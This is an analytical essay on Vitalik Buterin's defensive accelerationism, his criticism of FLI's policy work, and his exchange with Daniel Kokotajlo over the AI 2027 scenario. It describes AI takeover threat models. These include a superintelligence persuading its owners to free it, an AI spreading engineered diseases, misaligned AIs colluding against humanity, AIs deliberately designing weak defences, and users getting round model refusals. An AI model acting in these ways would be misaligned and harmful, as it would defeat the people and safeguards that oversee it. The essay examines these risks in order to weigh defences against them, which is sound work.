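On 13 March 2026 Buterin published a long post on X about FLI. EtherWorld's *Vitalik Addresses Online Claims About His FLI Donation* quotes its opening, in which he complained that people often mention his donation and connect him to FLI's policy actions. He wanted to explain his connection to FLI and where he agreed and disagreed with it. He had already raised his concerns with FLI privately several times.

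Buterin objected to FLI's change of method. He wrote that in 2021 FLI had shown him a "comprehensive roadmap" for reducing all the major existential risks, along with work to promote peace and help people find out what is true. It had since pivoted internally to make cultural and political action its main method. He understood FLI's reasoning that AGI was coming fast and somebody had to counter the big AI companies' lobbying budgets. But he feared that large, well-funded political campaigns could lead to solutions that were "both authoritarian and fragile", even if nobody intended that.

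Bitcoinist's *Vitalik Buterin's SHIB Gift Backfires?* reproduces Buterin's main example, which concerns biological weapons. FLI's primary approach, as he described it, was to put guards into AI models and DNA-synthesis machines so that they refuse dangerous requests. Users can often get around a model's refusals, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it to stop refusing. People who rely entirely on refusals will then be tempted to ban open models. A ban still leaves other companies and countries free to build dangerous systems, so they will next be tempted to help one "good-guy AI company" dominate the world and keep everyone else below its level. Buterin thought such plans backfire very easily because "they make the rest of the world your enemy."

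He also objected that governments which restrict a dangerous technology nearly always exempt their own national security agencies, which he considered a source of the danger. He gave leaks from government laboratories as an example. Regulation could then leave the riskiest users unrestricted while taking the technology away from people who might have used it for defence.

Buterin preferred tools that protect people whoever the attacker is. An article on MEXC reports that he had recently set aside $40 million for secure hardware, biodefence and cybersecurity, including better air filtering and automatic testing for pathogens. An air filter works equally well against a virus from a state laboratory and one designed with a jailbroken chatbot, and nobody has to decide who may own a filter. The $40 million is less than a tenth of what FLI raised from his tokens.

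FLI did not immediately reply to a request for comment from CoinDesk, for which Malwa was writing. But its leaders, Tegmark and Aguirre, explain their reasons for political work in the opening message of the 2024 report. They argue that competition for profit pushes AI companies to cut corners and that voluntary promises will not stop them. Sixteen companies had made such promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Research fellowships can help people discover safer methods, but they cannot make companies use them. Later in 2024, FLI asked a panel of independent experts to grade six leading developers, and the panel found that none of those trying to build AGI had an adequate plan for keeping it safe and under human control.

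FLI can also point to a change in the EU's planned AI Act that came while it was lobbying. In August 2021 it urged the European Commission to cover general-purpose AI systems, such as GPT-3, in the Act. The Slovenian presidency of the EU then drafted provisions that left them out. FLI kept lobbying, and in May 2022 the French presidency restored requirements for their developers. FLI calls its own role "instrumental", which is hard to verify because many others were lobbying too. Still, the change is a good example of a result that spending on air filters could not have achieved.

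The dates also suggest that FLI did not pivot suddenly. It had worked on AI policy since 2017, and it sent those recommendations to Brussels three months after Buterin's gift. It also continued with the rest of its plan. It started a research programme on the effects of nuclear war in 2022, and in 2024 it was still campaigning for a treaty on autonomous weapons, which is at least an attempt to restrain the national security agencies that Buterin worries about.

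His claim about scale is better supported. In 2022 FLI spent 15 per cent of its $4.4 million budget, or about $660,000, on staff for advocacy in the EU and the United States. In 2024 it spent $5.3 million on policy. The two figures do not cover quite the same things, but spending on policy clearly grew. FLI still spent a little less on policy and outreach together than on grantmaking in 2024, so "primary method" was probably an exaggeration for that year. The description looked fairer by late 2026, when three of the four recent projects on FLI's home page were public campaigns or events and the fourth was its index of company safety.

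I find Buterin's warning about refusals stronger than his warning about where they lead, because people do get round them and a safety plan that depends on nobody doing so is a bad one. But supporting one dominant company would take several more steps, and FLI has shown little sign of taking them. It refuses donations from companies trying to build AGI and publicly grades those companies on their failings. A Global AGI Agency would concentrate power in a different way, though funding a study of one is not the same as calling for it. FLI could also answer that even imperfect guards on synthesis machines are worth having alongside filters and tests. Buterin might well agree, since he objected to putting "all your eggs" into that strategy.

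Buterin could do little about the disagreement except publish it. FLI describes his gift as unconditional and states in *Finances* that he has no formal or informal role in its decisions. EtherWorld reports that he claimed no such role and believed that giving money does not entitle a donor to a say in policy. MIRI's anonymous investor, by contrast, had at least controlled how fast MIRI could spend. Buterin had just asked coin-makers not to give him power he did not want. He then gave FLI a great deal of that power without conditions, because he thought the tokens would raise very little.

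The break was only partial, and Buterin was "heartened" by FLI's recent work, including its research on how to keep AI from concentrating power. He particularly praised the FLI-supported Pro-Human AI Declaration, calling it a very good philosophical path forward and saying it united conservatives, progressives and libertarians, as well as America, Europe and China. The declaration calls for keeping humans in charge and warns that power concentrated through AI could threaten civil liberties and democratic government.

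## Defensive accelerationism: accepting the danger, refusing concentrated control

When Buterin warned in 2026 that FLI's campaigns could lead to authoritarian solutions, he was applying an argument from his essay *My techno-optimism*. He published it on 27 November 2023, a month after Marc Andreessen's "techno-optimist manifesto" and ten days after OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. Fortune (2023) described the 10,000-word essay as a response to Andreessen, but Buterin was also arguing with people who wanted a trusted few to control AI.

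Buterin agrees with Andreessen that technology has brought great benefits. Both world wars show up as dips on a chart of life expectancy over the past century, but the gains from better food, sanitation and medicine far outweigh them. He therefore thinks that delaying technology by even a decade would be extremely harmful. He disagrees with Andreessen about where progress comes from, arguing that the profit motive alone will not lead developers to the technologies people most need. The ozone layer is recovering because governments signed the Montreal Protocol, and solar power became cheap because decades of worry about the climate led people to pay for research.

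### What he accepts about AI

Buterin thinks pessimists have been wrong about nearly every earlier invention, but he makes an exception for AI because it could become the planet's new apex species. He accepts the instrumental convergence argument and adds that nobody knows how to give a superintelligent AI a goal of protecting people that would hold in situations its makers had not foreseen. As in his earlier comparisons with nuclear war, he warns that a hostile AI might leave no survivors, adding this time that "even Mars may not be safe."

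He called this a speculative hypothesis, though one that had survived more than a decade of scrutiny. He also cited a 2022 survey in which machine-learning researchers put the chance that AI would kill everyone at 5 to 10 per cent on average, about the same as a person's chance of dying from an injury or another non-biological cause.

The survey figure was less precise than Buterin made it sound. AI Impacts, the group behind the survey, had asked about human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, and the 5 and 10 per cent were median answers to two versions of the question. The version that got 10 per cent covered only disasters caused by people's inability to control AI, so it should have got the lower answer. When AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023, the medians for those two questions were again 5 and 10 per cent. Both surveys are too old to show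 what researchers think of today's systems.

Buterin also worries about a future in which humans survive superintelligent AI but lose control to it. When he asked people to name a depiction of a world with superintelligent AI that they would want to live in, the most common answer was Iain Banks's Culture novels. In the novels, machines called Minds look after humans, who live in comfort for about 400 years. Buterin objects that the Minds make all the decisions and the humans are effectively pets.

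Buterin does not think a society like the one in *Star Trek*, where computers obey an ordinary human crew, would last. Civilizations that let their machines decide would outcompete the others, and a machine might persuade its owners to free it. He asks readers to imagine being the legal slave of an eight-year-old, and guesses that most of them could persuade the child to sign a document freeing them. He therefore does not think preventing AI from taking over by force is enough for a good future.

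### Why he will not trust a small group

Buterin saw "far too many plans to save the world" that would give a few people "extreme and opaque power" and hope they used it well. He objected to these plans because of how AI changes what a ruler can do.

Rulers used to have limited reach and attention. Buterin quotes a Chinese proverb, "the sky is high, the emperor is far away". An emperor had to work through local officials, who never carried out his wishes exactly, and nobody could watch everyone. Modern transport extended rulers' reach in the twentieth century, which Buterin thinks partly explains the totalitarian empires of the 1940s. AI could remove the limit on their attention too. OpenAI was then serving over a hundred million customers with 500 employees, and he feared that similar tools would let a political elite of 500, or even a board of five, control a whole country. Such a government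 could let a protest go ahead and quietly find the protesters afterwards.

Rulers have also needed other people to carry out their violence, and some of those people refuse. Buterin credits them with preventing nuclear wars, allowing the Berlin Wall to open, and saving lives during the Holocaust. A robot army would have nobody to refuse. In his example, a dictator gets drunk at 10 p.m., gets angry about insults on Twitter at 11, and has a robot fleet across the border before midnight. The dictator would not need to justify the war either. Buterin quotes a pseudonymous writer, 0xAlpha, who points out that even Hitler had to spend years persuading Germans to fight.

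A bad regime with these powers could become permanent. In the past, opponents always had some distant place to hide, regroup and eventually change things. A regime that could watch the whole world might leave them none. Bostrom had raised the same worry about singletons in 2005. Buterin explains the worry further, arguing that a government that no longer depends on its officials' diligence or its soldiers' loyalty has lost two of the weaknesses that bring dictatorships down.

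The first two dangers could arise without a world government. A dozen rival states could each have automated police and a robot army, and people in all of them would be less free, though some might still escape abroad. Ordinary people would therefore need some protection of their own, because dividing AI among more governments would not address Buterin's fears.

His last piece of evidence came from recent events at OpenAI. The company had an unusual structure in which a nonprofit board, meant to put humanity's interests ahead of profit, could dismiss the chief executive. When the board dismissed Sam Altman, it relied on information it kept secret and would not explain its decision, and the staff threatened to resign together unless he returned. Buterin blamed an "undemocratic and unaccountable board of five people". Four of the six directors had removed Altman, but the error hardly weakens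 Buterin's point.

The OpenAI episode is better evidence that a small trusted group can fail through incompetence than that it can become a tyranny. The board lost within days because it needed the employees more than they needed it. A board whose AI could do the employees' work would not have had to give in, so the episode is stronger evidence of danger when combined with Buterin's earlier point about machines that replace the people who might refuse.

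### Defence without a protector

The "d" in d/acc stands for defence, decentralization, democracy and differential. Buterin wants people to speed up work on technologies that make defence easier than attack, and to choose those that do not depend on a central authority.

His main example is Switzerland, where the cantons hold much of the power, referendums settle major decisions, and many people do not know who their president is. He thinks this decentralised system has survived partly through good political strategy and partly because mountains are hard to invade. People who can easily defend themselves have less need of a strong ruler to protect them. He sees the opposite on the Eurasian steppe, where armies could ride in from any direction. In *d/acc*, his follow-up published on 5 January, Buterin (2025) wrote that wherever defence is hard, he expects a period of war of all against all,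 and then rule by the strongest.

Mountains make freedom possible but do not guarantee it. Buterin notes that when the emperor is far away, local strongmen may steal from people and oppress them. If outsiders cannot invade a valley, they also cannot free its people from such strongmen.

Buterin's second reason for favouring defence comes from Gitcoin Grants, a funding programme for Ethereum projects that used a formula giving more matching money to projects with many supporters. In its fourth round, some of the highest earners were Twitter influencers whom part of the community disliked. Buterin proposed that people should also be able to pay a dollar to reduce what a project received, and "lots of people hated it". He concluded that groups without a leader find it much harder to punish than to reward, which is why even democratic organizations often leave punishment to a small board. Protective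 technology reduces the need for punishment. If a vaccine arrives quickly, for example, nobody has to punish people for spreading the disease.

He divides defence into four fields:

- Large-scale physical defence includes infrastructure that keeps working in a disaster. Buterin's example is Starlink, whose satellites kept Ukraine online during the Russian invasion.
- Biological defence, the field in which his fund Balvi works, includes cleaner indoor air. Filters would slow an outbreak while local laboratories made an open-source vaccine that people could spray into their own noses, all within a month.
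- Cyber defence deals with attacks where reasonable people agree on who the attacker is. A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else, can use a digital passport to prove that someone is a unique citizen of a country without revealing which one. A website could then keep out fake accounts without learning anyone's name.
- Information defence is for cases where people disagree about who the attacker is. Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, adds a correction to a post if users from across the political spectrum approve of it, so one side cannot push a note through by numbers alone.

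Starlink is an awkward choice, because one company controls it. It protected Ukraine very well, but in 2022 its owner, Elon Musk, refused a Ukrainian request to extend coverage to Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet.

Buterin admits that the categories are imperfect. Nuclear weapons favour attack, while nuclear power favours neither side. He also concedes that one could accuse him of "shoehorning" when he calls some tools for reaching agreement a form of defence. In 2025 he connected three of the fields to AI more directly, arguing that an AI trying to take over might hack computers, create a plague, or persuade people to trust it or to distrust one another, and that each method has a matching defence.

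In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, written two days after the essay came out, the physicist Michael Nielsen observed that Buterin had brought together ideas people often think are in conflict (Nielsen 2023). But someone also has to pay for defensive technology. Clean air, for example, is a public good, so companies have little reason to supply enough of it.

Buterin's latest answer in 2025 was "deep funding". Jurors answer only small questions, such as which of two projects contributed more to a third, because people are bad at large ones. In one study, people offered about $80 to save birds whether the number was 2,000 or 200,000. Anyone can then submit an AI model that estimates the remaining comparisons, and the system combines the models that best match the jurors' answers. This method might divide a fund fairly, but someone still has to provide the money.

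### The debt to differential technology development

Buterin tells effective altruists that d/acc is a "re-branding" of their own principle of differential technology development, with more emphasis on liberal and democratic values. Bostrom proposed that principle in 2002. He thought people probably could not stop technology altogether but could affect the order in which inventions arrive, so they should slow the dangerous ones and speed up those that reduce the danger. For example, a vaccine is worth far more if it arrives before an engineered virus than after it. Buterin refers readers to a 2022 account of the principle by Oxford researchers.

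Buterin changed the substance of differential technology development as well as its name. As Bostrom described it, the idea does not depend on who controls the protective technology. The cameras and microphones of Bostrom's "High-tech Panopticon" could count as protective, since they might catch someone building a plague. Buterin's version excludes them because they work only if everyone submits to whoever watches the screens.

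In 2025 Buterin quoted Bostrom's scenario, including the "freedom tag", and replied that "the center is often itself the source of risk". He cited Covid as evidence, writing that government-funded research may have started the pandemic and that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus travels through the air. The first claim is still only a possibility. The second is better established and a better parallel for AI safety, because a central body that everyone relies on can do great harm just by being wrong.

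He also kept the accelerating half of the principle but made much less use of the slowing half. This helped him appeal to accelerationists, since he could present d/acc as a more selective kind of e/acc. He argued that telling AI developers to "just stop" gives them nothing to do, whereas the message of d/acc is to build profitable things but choose them carefully. Wiblin said the essay had won praise from both sides, and the start-up investor Entrepreneur First began a programme called def/acc.

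The agreement was limited. In a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026), Buterin debates e/acc founder Guillaume Verdon on whether anyone can or should steer AI. Buterin was also extending the defensive idea under another name. In March 2026 he introduced "sanctuary technologies", and ten days later the Ethereum Foundation issued a 38-page mandate in the same spirit, according to Blockchain Commons. *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026) discusses these technologies as systems that keep people safe without taking away their freedom.

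### One body, many AIs, or a merger

Buterin said in 2023 that his four fields did not yet address how to stop a superintelligence. He then considered three ways people might live with superintelligent AI.

Many people who worry about AI would have one body build it. Buterin's example is MAGIC, a proposed multinational consortium for building AGI, which he thought would naturally turn into a minimal world government if it succeeded. He considered the pivotal act a similar idea, and described it more gently than Yudkowsky had, as a single act that leaves humans in charge of a world where defence is easier.

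His practical objection was that people do not trust anyone with this much power. He had run nine small polls on three platforms, asking whether people would rather let one group (a company, a government or a multinational body) monopolize advanced AI with a ten-year lead or have everyone wait ten years. A majority chose delay in all nine polls, by at least two to one in seven of them.

The polls are weak evidence about the public, since the people who see Buterin's posts probably distrust central power more than most. Preventing everyone in the world from building advanced AI for ten years would also take an authority of some kind, and he did not ask whom people would trust with that. Although he is very uneasy about slowing technology down, he wondered whether a strict policy might be more popular than licensing. It would ban extremely advanced AI research outright and require permitted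 models to be open source.

Opponents of a single body usually prefer what Buterin calls polytheistic AI, in which many companies and people develop many AIs and none gets far ahead of the rest. His experience as the founder of Ethereum made him doubt that such a balance would last. Ethereum's developers try to keep any single program from running more than half of the network, to preserve the redundancy he had recommended in 2016. One program, Prysm, once had more than 70 per cent, and its share fell below 45 per cent only because people campaigned for others to switch. Many ordinary markets also tend towards monopoly.

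Superintelligent AIs would be harder to keep in balance. An AI that can improve itself may pull ahead very quickly, and social pressure from humans will not restrain it once it is stronger than they are. Buterin agrees with much of Bostrom's case for expecting a singleton but rejects aiming for one. He adds that even a stable balance among superintelligences could leave humans as pets.

He leaned towards a third path, in which people merge with their tools. The first step is modest: image editors in which an artist and an AI take turns improving a picture. If people give feedback at each step, they have less reason to hand the planning over to the machine, which may make the machine less likely to do something nobody wanted. Brain-computer interfaces, biological improvements to the brain and perhaps mind uploading would come later. Because these technologies read and write people's minds,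 he wanted a security-minded open-source movement, rather than closed companies, to lead their development.

Buterin needed the stranger later stages because, on his own figures, faster brain interfaces would not be enough for people to keep up with AI. He imagined an AI that thinks a thousand times faster than people do, and interfaces that cut the time to exchange a message from seconds to milliseconds. To such an AI, a one-second wait would feel like 17 minutes, and a one-millisecond wait like a second. But the interface would not speed up the person's thinking, so a person who needed a minute to think would keep the AI waiting for what feels like 17 hours. A competitor who left the person out would win, which was Buterin's own argument against *Star Trek*. Only a human mind that ran much faster would avoid this problem, and it is not obvious how human that mind would remain.

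He was much less committed to this alternative than to his rejection of concentrated power. He had heard of the option only "more recently", admitted that its later stages get weird, and said that something like it "feels like" the most natural way to keep humans in charge of a superintelligent world. In 2025 he repeated the plan and said it was far from original to him.

### Liability and the emergency brake

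AI-safety researchers made the criticism that Buterin found most compelling. They told him that the world could build all his defences in time if superintelligence were fifty years away, but that somebody would also have to slow the dangerous work if AGI were three years away and superintelligence three more. He conceded that the 2023 essay had no specific strategy for this, and in the follow-up he asked what regulation he would support if the risk was high and perhaps five years remained.

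Buterin was wary of AI rules that could quickly become outdated. California's SB-1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a leading model for about $6 million. Buterin also expected any government to exempt its own military, which he thought was the most likely source of a disaster.

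His first proposal was legal liability, which makes people pay for damage without specifying in advance how they must prevent it. He preferred to place it on users, because someone who has to answer for what an AI does will want one that checks back often, like a "mecha suit" for the mind, rather than one that pursues its own plans. Since many users could not pay for a catastrophe, he would also hold liable the companies that develop AI models or offer them as a service. More unusually, he suggested liability for the owners of any equipment that an AI hijacks to cause a catastrophe, so that everyone with a computer or a laboratory would have a reason to secure it.

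A court can't award damages after human extinction, so liability would have to work through smaller accidents and the fear of them. Making owners liable could also work against decentralization by putting the world's computers under fewer owners. For example, a small clinic that fears a ruinous lawsuit may move its computing to Amazon, which can afford better security. Buterin did warn against imposing liability everywhere, because it can keep small innovators out.

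His second proposal, for use only if liability proved too weak, was a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years at a critical moment. In one version, manufacturers would put a trusted chip in industrial AI hardware but not in consumer devices. The hardware would run only if three major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties, each published a digital signature every week. The same three signatures would work for every machine, so nobody could withhold one to shut down a competitor without shutting down everyone else.

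This resembles the joint permission that Bostrom had suggested as a safeguard for mass surveillance. Buterin's three bodies would have much less power than Bostrom's watchers. They could not read anyone's messages, choose what people build, or carry on alone while everyone else stopped. But they could halt nearly all advanced AI worldwide, which is still a narrow form of central control.

Requiring all three signatures means that any one body can stop a dangerous AI, but also that anyone who captures one body can stop everything. Suppose each body has a 2 per cent chance each year of being prevented from signing, independently of the others. The chance of an unwanted halt is then about 6 per cent a year. If two signatures were enough, it would fall to about 0.1 per cent, but a single body could no longer stop a dangerous AI on its own. The more hospitals and banks depend on AI, the more a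 body could demand in exchange for its signature.

The effect of a pause also depends on machines without the chip. Buterin argued that building the pause into hardware would make it difficult to exempt armies. But a government could exempt itself by ordering some machines built without the chip. Suppose its secret project has 2 per cent of the world's computing power, and a pause leaves only 5 per cent running, including the project's share. The project would then have 40 per cent of the remaining computing power, which could give it a decisive strategic advantage, even though the pause was meant to prevent anyone from dominating.

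Random inspections might catch such a project, but only if inspectors could enter military sites, and no government allows that lightly. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that AI's dependence on a very specific chip supply chain gives governments leverage, but that efforts to restrain AI can also do more harm than good. When one critic called the pause naive without military enforcement, Buterin agreed, according to Coinlive, that it was a daunting task and replied that nearly every proposal for dealing with strong AI is difficult.

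Similar hardware can serve a single government. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes chips that report their location, which could help the United States and its allies keep the chips from rivals. Buterin disliked that use because it assumes that only one side deserves trust. He wanted any necessary limits to apply equally to everyone. The chip cannot guarantee this, because whoever sets up the scheme decides which bodies hold the keys.

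He called both proposals temporary stopgaps because a laptop will probably be able to do in about five years what a supercomputer can do now. Extending the lock to laptops would require the intrusive control he was trying to avoid. In 2023 he had written that someone would eventually build a superintelligence unless a world government could find and stop every small group working on its own machines. He does not want that government, so a pause has to give people enough time to build defences that still work when almost anyone can build a dangerous AI.

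## Whether defence can work if AI advances suddenly

Defences usually improve because people learn why earlier ones failed. Supporters of a single controlling power doubt that this can work against a superintelligence, which might win the first time it tries. Buterin, the founder of d/acc, concedes a surprising amount of this argument. Whether his program can still work given that concession depends mostly on how far and how suddenly the leading AI pulls ahead.

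### The objection that there may be no second try

In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin treated smog, acid rain and the hole in the ozone layer as part of the normal course of progress, in which one version of civilization's technology causes a problem and the next version solves it. A LessWrong reader noted that these problems had existed for years before anyone fixed them, and asked what happens if some version causes a problem big enough to kill everyone quickly.

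Nielsen calls the same pattern a governance feedback loop, in which people work harder to contain a threat as it gets worse. He approves of d/acc as a way to strengthen that loop, but he worries about "recipes for ruin", technologies that threaten civilization and are trivially easy to make once someone knows how. He finds d/acc very sensible if no such recipes exist, but if some do, as in Bostrom's urn, he calls it a good start that leaves out the main problem of how to avoid discovering them. Fast AI research makes this problem worse, because it could lead to the discovery of such a recipe before anyone has decided whether to look for one.

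Another reader thought defence might lag even if people worked on it just as hard. An AI can learn to manipulate people by trying things and measuring what works, but teaching it to protect people from manipulation is harder because someone first has to specify what counts as manipulation.

The objection is also a problem for supporters of a singleton, which would get only one try too. As Yudkowsky warned, its builders would have to align their AI on the first critical attempt, because nobody would be strong enough to correct a failure. The objection therefore favours a singleton only if one careful builder is more likely to succeed than a world full of defenders.

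### Steady growth and sudden leaps

In his 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin said that if every AI grows exponentially at the same rate, the ratios of power between them stay the same, but if growth is faster than exponential, a small lead widens. The worst case, in his view, is a sudden jump. Somebody who discovered nanotechnology, say, or a way to get a hundred times more computing power could use it to find all the other improvements first and then take over. He doubted that such an unpredictable race would produce "a bunch of horses that roughly stay within sight of each other".

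Buterin's estimate in that interview of an 8 or 9 per cent chance of doom rested partly on his suspicion that recent progress had come from one big insight, that training an AI is worth spending a billion dollars on rather than a hundred, and that nobody could repeat that leap. This surprised Wiblin, since GPT-4 had cost only something like $100 million and a big company could spend far more. Wiblin also called 10 per cent almost the most inconvenient probability, because people should speed up if the chance were one in a thousand and obviously change course if it were one in two. Buterin agreed and compared it to Covid, which was bad enough to need a response but mild enough for people to argue about which one.

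He was unsure how long the world had, and put some probability on five years, some on fifty and some on five hundred. Most of d/acc is for the longer periods, though he thought it would also give a pause a purpose. He had less to suggest for the five-year case. He liked the British government's approach of learning to test AI models before acting, so that it could act sensibly at a critical moment. He thought a government that acted too early would have "cried wolf". But he admitted that nobody knows whether there will be a fire alarm for AGI, and a sudden leap might come without one.

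He even described a pivotal act as an AI carrying out the whole d/acc plan, burning every chip farm to gain a couple of decades, and then disappearing. On that description, d/acc and the pivotal act lead to much the same world, but differ in who brings it about and whether anyone else has a say.

### What a lead is worth

Suppose the leader's capability doubles every *T* months and a rival follows the same path *L* months behind. The rival is then *L*/*T* doublings behind, so the leader is 2^(*L*/*T*) times as capable.

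The usual source for *T* is the time horizon, a measure from the AI evaluator METR. It is the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the time horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months. The earlier rates below come from Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025).

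| Period | Doubling time | Ratio with a 6-month lead | Ratio with a 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run average to 2025 | 210 days | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| 2024 | 185 days | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| 2025, to August | 135 days | 2.6 | 6.5 |
| November 2026 | 3.6 months | 3.2 | 10 |

In Buterin's reassuring case, the doubling time is constant, so the ratio between the leader and a rival six months behind stays the same. But the doubling time has been shrinking, so a six-month lead now gives a larger advantage than it did two years ago. If the figures are comparable, the world is already in a mild version of his middle case, where the leader pulls away.

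A defender can hold out against a more capable attacker. If holding a position takes a fifth of the capability needed to break into it, the defender can be 8.4 months behind at the present rate of progress. At the old rate, when capability doubled every 210 days, it could have been 16 months behind. Defensive technology increases the defender's advantage, but each doubling of that advantage lets the defender be only one more doubling time behind, and doubling times have been getting shorter.

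The formula no longer holds after a sudden leap, because *L* stops measuring the gap. If a leader who is six months ahead finds a hundredfold improvement, the ratio rises from about 3.2 to about 320. It stays there at least until the rival finds the same improvement, and the leader could use that time to find the next one. Defences such as air filters and software patches could not plausibly give defenders a 320-fold advantage.

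These numbers are only a rough guide to power. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that nobody has a scale for AI capability on which each extra unit means the same amount of improvement. A model that can do tasks three times as long is not necessarily three times as good at taking over a country or stopping a takeover. One reader of Buterin's 2023 essay suggested that real-world power might grow only with the logarithm of computing power. In that case, a hundredfold increase in computing power would add little, and armies with weaker but reliable AIs could defeat a stronger AI that had escaped, because they would have more computers and weapons.

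The horizons are also hard to measure. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimated horizon of about 12 hours for one model, with a 95 per cent range from 5.3 to 66. The doubling time is more reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reports that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent after allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks, though the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

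### The exchange over *AI 2027*

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which one company reaches superhuman AI within a few years. In the ending where the AI race continues, an AI called Consensus-1 comes to control the world. In mid-2030 it quietly infects almost everyone with a dozen engineered diseases, triggers them with a chemical spray, and sends drones after the survivors. Buterin replied in July with *My response to AI 2027*. He expected superhuman AI to arrive later than 2027, but he set the timing aside and asked why everyone else would be so helpless.

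His general complaint was that in the scenario the leading AI gains godlike powers while everyone else's defences hardly improve, even though people have cured cancer and ageing by 2029. He argued that if the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can put sensors, lamps and filters in people's buildings.

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, saw no contradiction. He imagined the leading companies absorbing or crushing their competitors in 2028. The same few AIs would then develop nearly all the new technology while pursuing their own goals, and the second-strongest AI would not be on humanity's side.

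Buterin estimated that cleaner air could cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of four, telling infected people at once by three, and even a crude boost to the immune system by 1.5. Together these give an 18-fold reduction, and he gave a range of 10 to 20. He thought this would stop every existing airborne disease, including measles. A person with measles infects 12 to 18 others where nobody is immune, and an outbreak dies out only if that number falls below one. A 20-fold reduction would therefore be enough to stop measles, but a 10-fold reduction would not. Coverage matters even more. If measures that cut spread 18-fold applied to only half of all contacts, a person who would otherwise infect 18 others would still infect 9.5 on average.

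Buterin accepted that a biological war against an AI would be extremely dangerous. He argued only that a good chance of an attack partly failing might deter an AI that already had a powerful position to lose. Kokotajlo granted that real events would probably be messier than the scenario, and that careful preparation could foil any particular weapon. He still thought humans would lose, because by then the AI would be more skilled and in a stronger position. Deterrence would also be weak against an AI that already ran the armies, since it could survive a failed attack and try again.

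Buterin was more optimistic about computer security than most experts, as he acknowledged. In the short run, an attacker with exclusive use of a superhuman bug-finder would find many bugs. But once developers have such tools too, they can find the bugs before releasing their software, and prove that critical programs lack certain flaws. Part of his evidence, a decline in bugs per thousand lines of code, came from an AI-generated survey and is weak. His better argument was that if a hundred million copies of a superintelligent AI cannot write secure code for the systems that keep people alive, superintelligence is much less powerful than the scenario supposes.

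Kokotajlo replied that secure code would not be enough, because France might keep its power grid safe from hackers and still face an army of robots built by the world's two largest economies. Buterin's defence depended on local authorities, rather than puppets of Consensus-1, controlling physical security. He thought this was uncertain and would require governments to choose well. Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, doubted that local police forces could resist a national army run by AI.

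To help people resist superhuman persuasion, Buterin wanted them to have loyal AI advisers, running on their own devices and only slightly less capable than the persuader. He knew that giving one to everybody would take too long, but thought that giving them to politicians, officials and programmers might be enough. Kokotajlo answered that in the scenario nobody learns to make an AI loyal to anyone. The American company has no trustworthy rival, and American leaders would not trust an adviser from its Chinese competitor. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, thought it mattered more whether people could learn to check an AI's loyalty. The AIs would have to stop them from finding out how, which might be hard for AIs that were only somewhat superhuman.

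Yudkowsky, who had not yet read Buterin's essay, asked why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of the psychosis that chatbots sometimes cause. If defence naturally kept pace, someone should have built one. The question is fair, but such an AI may be missing only because nobody would pay for it, which is Buterin's own complaint about defensive technology.

Kokotajlo and his critics also disagreed about how long a lead is too long. He feared that defenders six months behind would lose, and said he would feel better if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader. Tom Davidson, who studies AI takeoff, thought six months would be fine, since building factories and armies takes years. At today's doubling time, a three-month lead puts the leader ahead by a factor of 1.8 and a six-month lead by a factor of 3.2, a difference that hardly seems decisive. If AIs doing their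 own research cut the doubling time to one month, those factors become 8 and 64. Most of this disagreement is therefore about takeoff.

Having several superintelligences might not help if all of them were misaligned. Finnveden expected them to cooperate against humanity and divide the gains, much as in the "values handshake" that Buterin had once admired. Davidson replied that one of them could betray the others to humans, who can use courts and contracts to make their own promises credible. Finnveden doubted that people would offer enough, or be able to judge which AI was telling the truth.

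The AI researcher Abram Demski raised what may be the most serious problem for d/acc. If AIs design the defences, misaligned AIs can design them badly. Davidson suggested asking an AI and a group of human experts separately for their fifty best ideas, and becoming suspicious if the AI left out a good one. Kokotajlo doubted this would settle anything. People already disagree about whether OpenAI's efforts at good corporate governance are sincere, and he expected a company's staff to argue just as inconclusively about their AI.

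Kokotajlo still agreed with several of Buterin's conclusions. He accepted that hostility to open-weight models becomes riskier if power is concentrating, and that building one aligned hegemon is not the only way forward. He wanted an international agreement to govern AGI, which he said would be a hegemon only in the sense that the UN Security Council is one. He objected mainly to Buterin's slogan that defence should "armor the sheep" more and hunt the wolves less. He pointed out that societies deal with murder by catching murderers, because giving everyone body armour is not feasible. He thought the world could tolerate some misaligned AIs as long as the most powerful ones were aligned.

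Buterin conceded that defence is unrealistic in worlds where one actor gets very far ahead and nobody else comes close to keeping up. He concluded that technology should spread widely enough to keep a balance of power, though he did not go so far as to say that anyone should speed up the most advanced AI just because it is open source. He still wanted to slow superintelligence down, preferably through a treaty on the most advanced hardware. His case against *AI 2027* therefore works only if someone outside the leading project has a trustworthy AI that is nearly as good. Kokotajlo gave reasons to doubt this, but he had also written a scenario in which it could not happen.

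### Evidence from 2026

When Buterin wrote his response, AI time horizons were doubling about every seven months, and he calculated that AIs would be able to do the equivalent of a whole human career on their own by the mid-2030s. Kinniment and colleagues now estimate that the best public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours. Reaching 80,000 hours, the length of a career, would take about eleven and a half more doublings. At 3.6 months each, that would happen in spring 2030. The trend may not last, but if it does, there will be several fewer years to build defences than Buterin was counting on.

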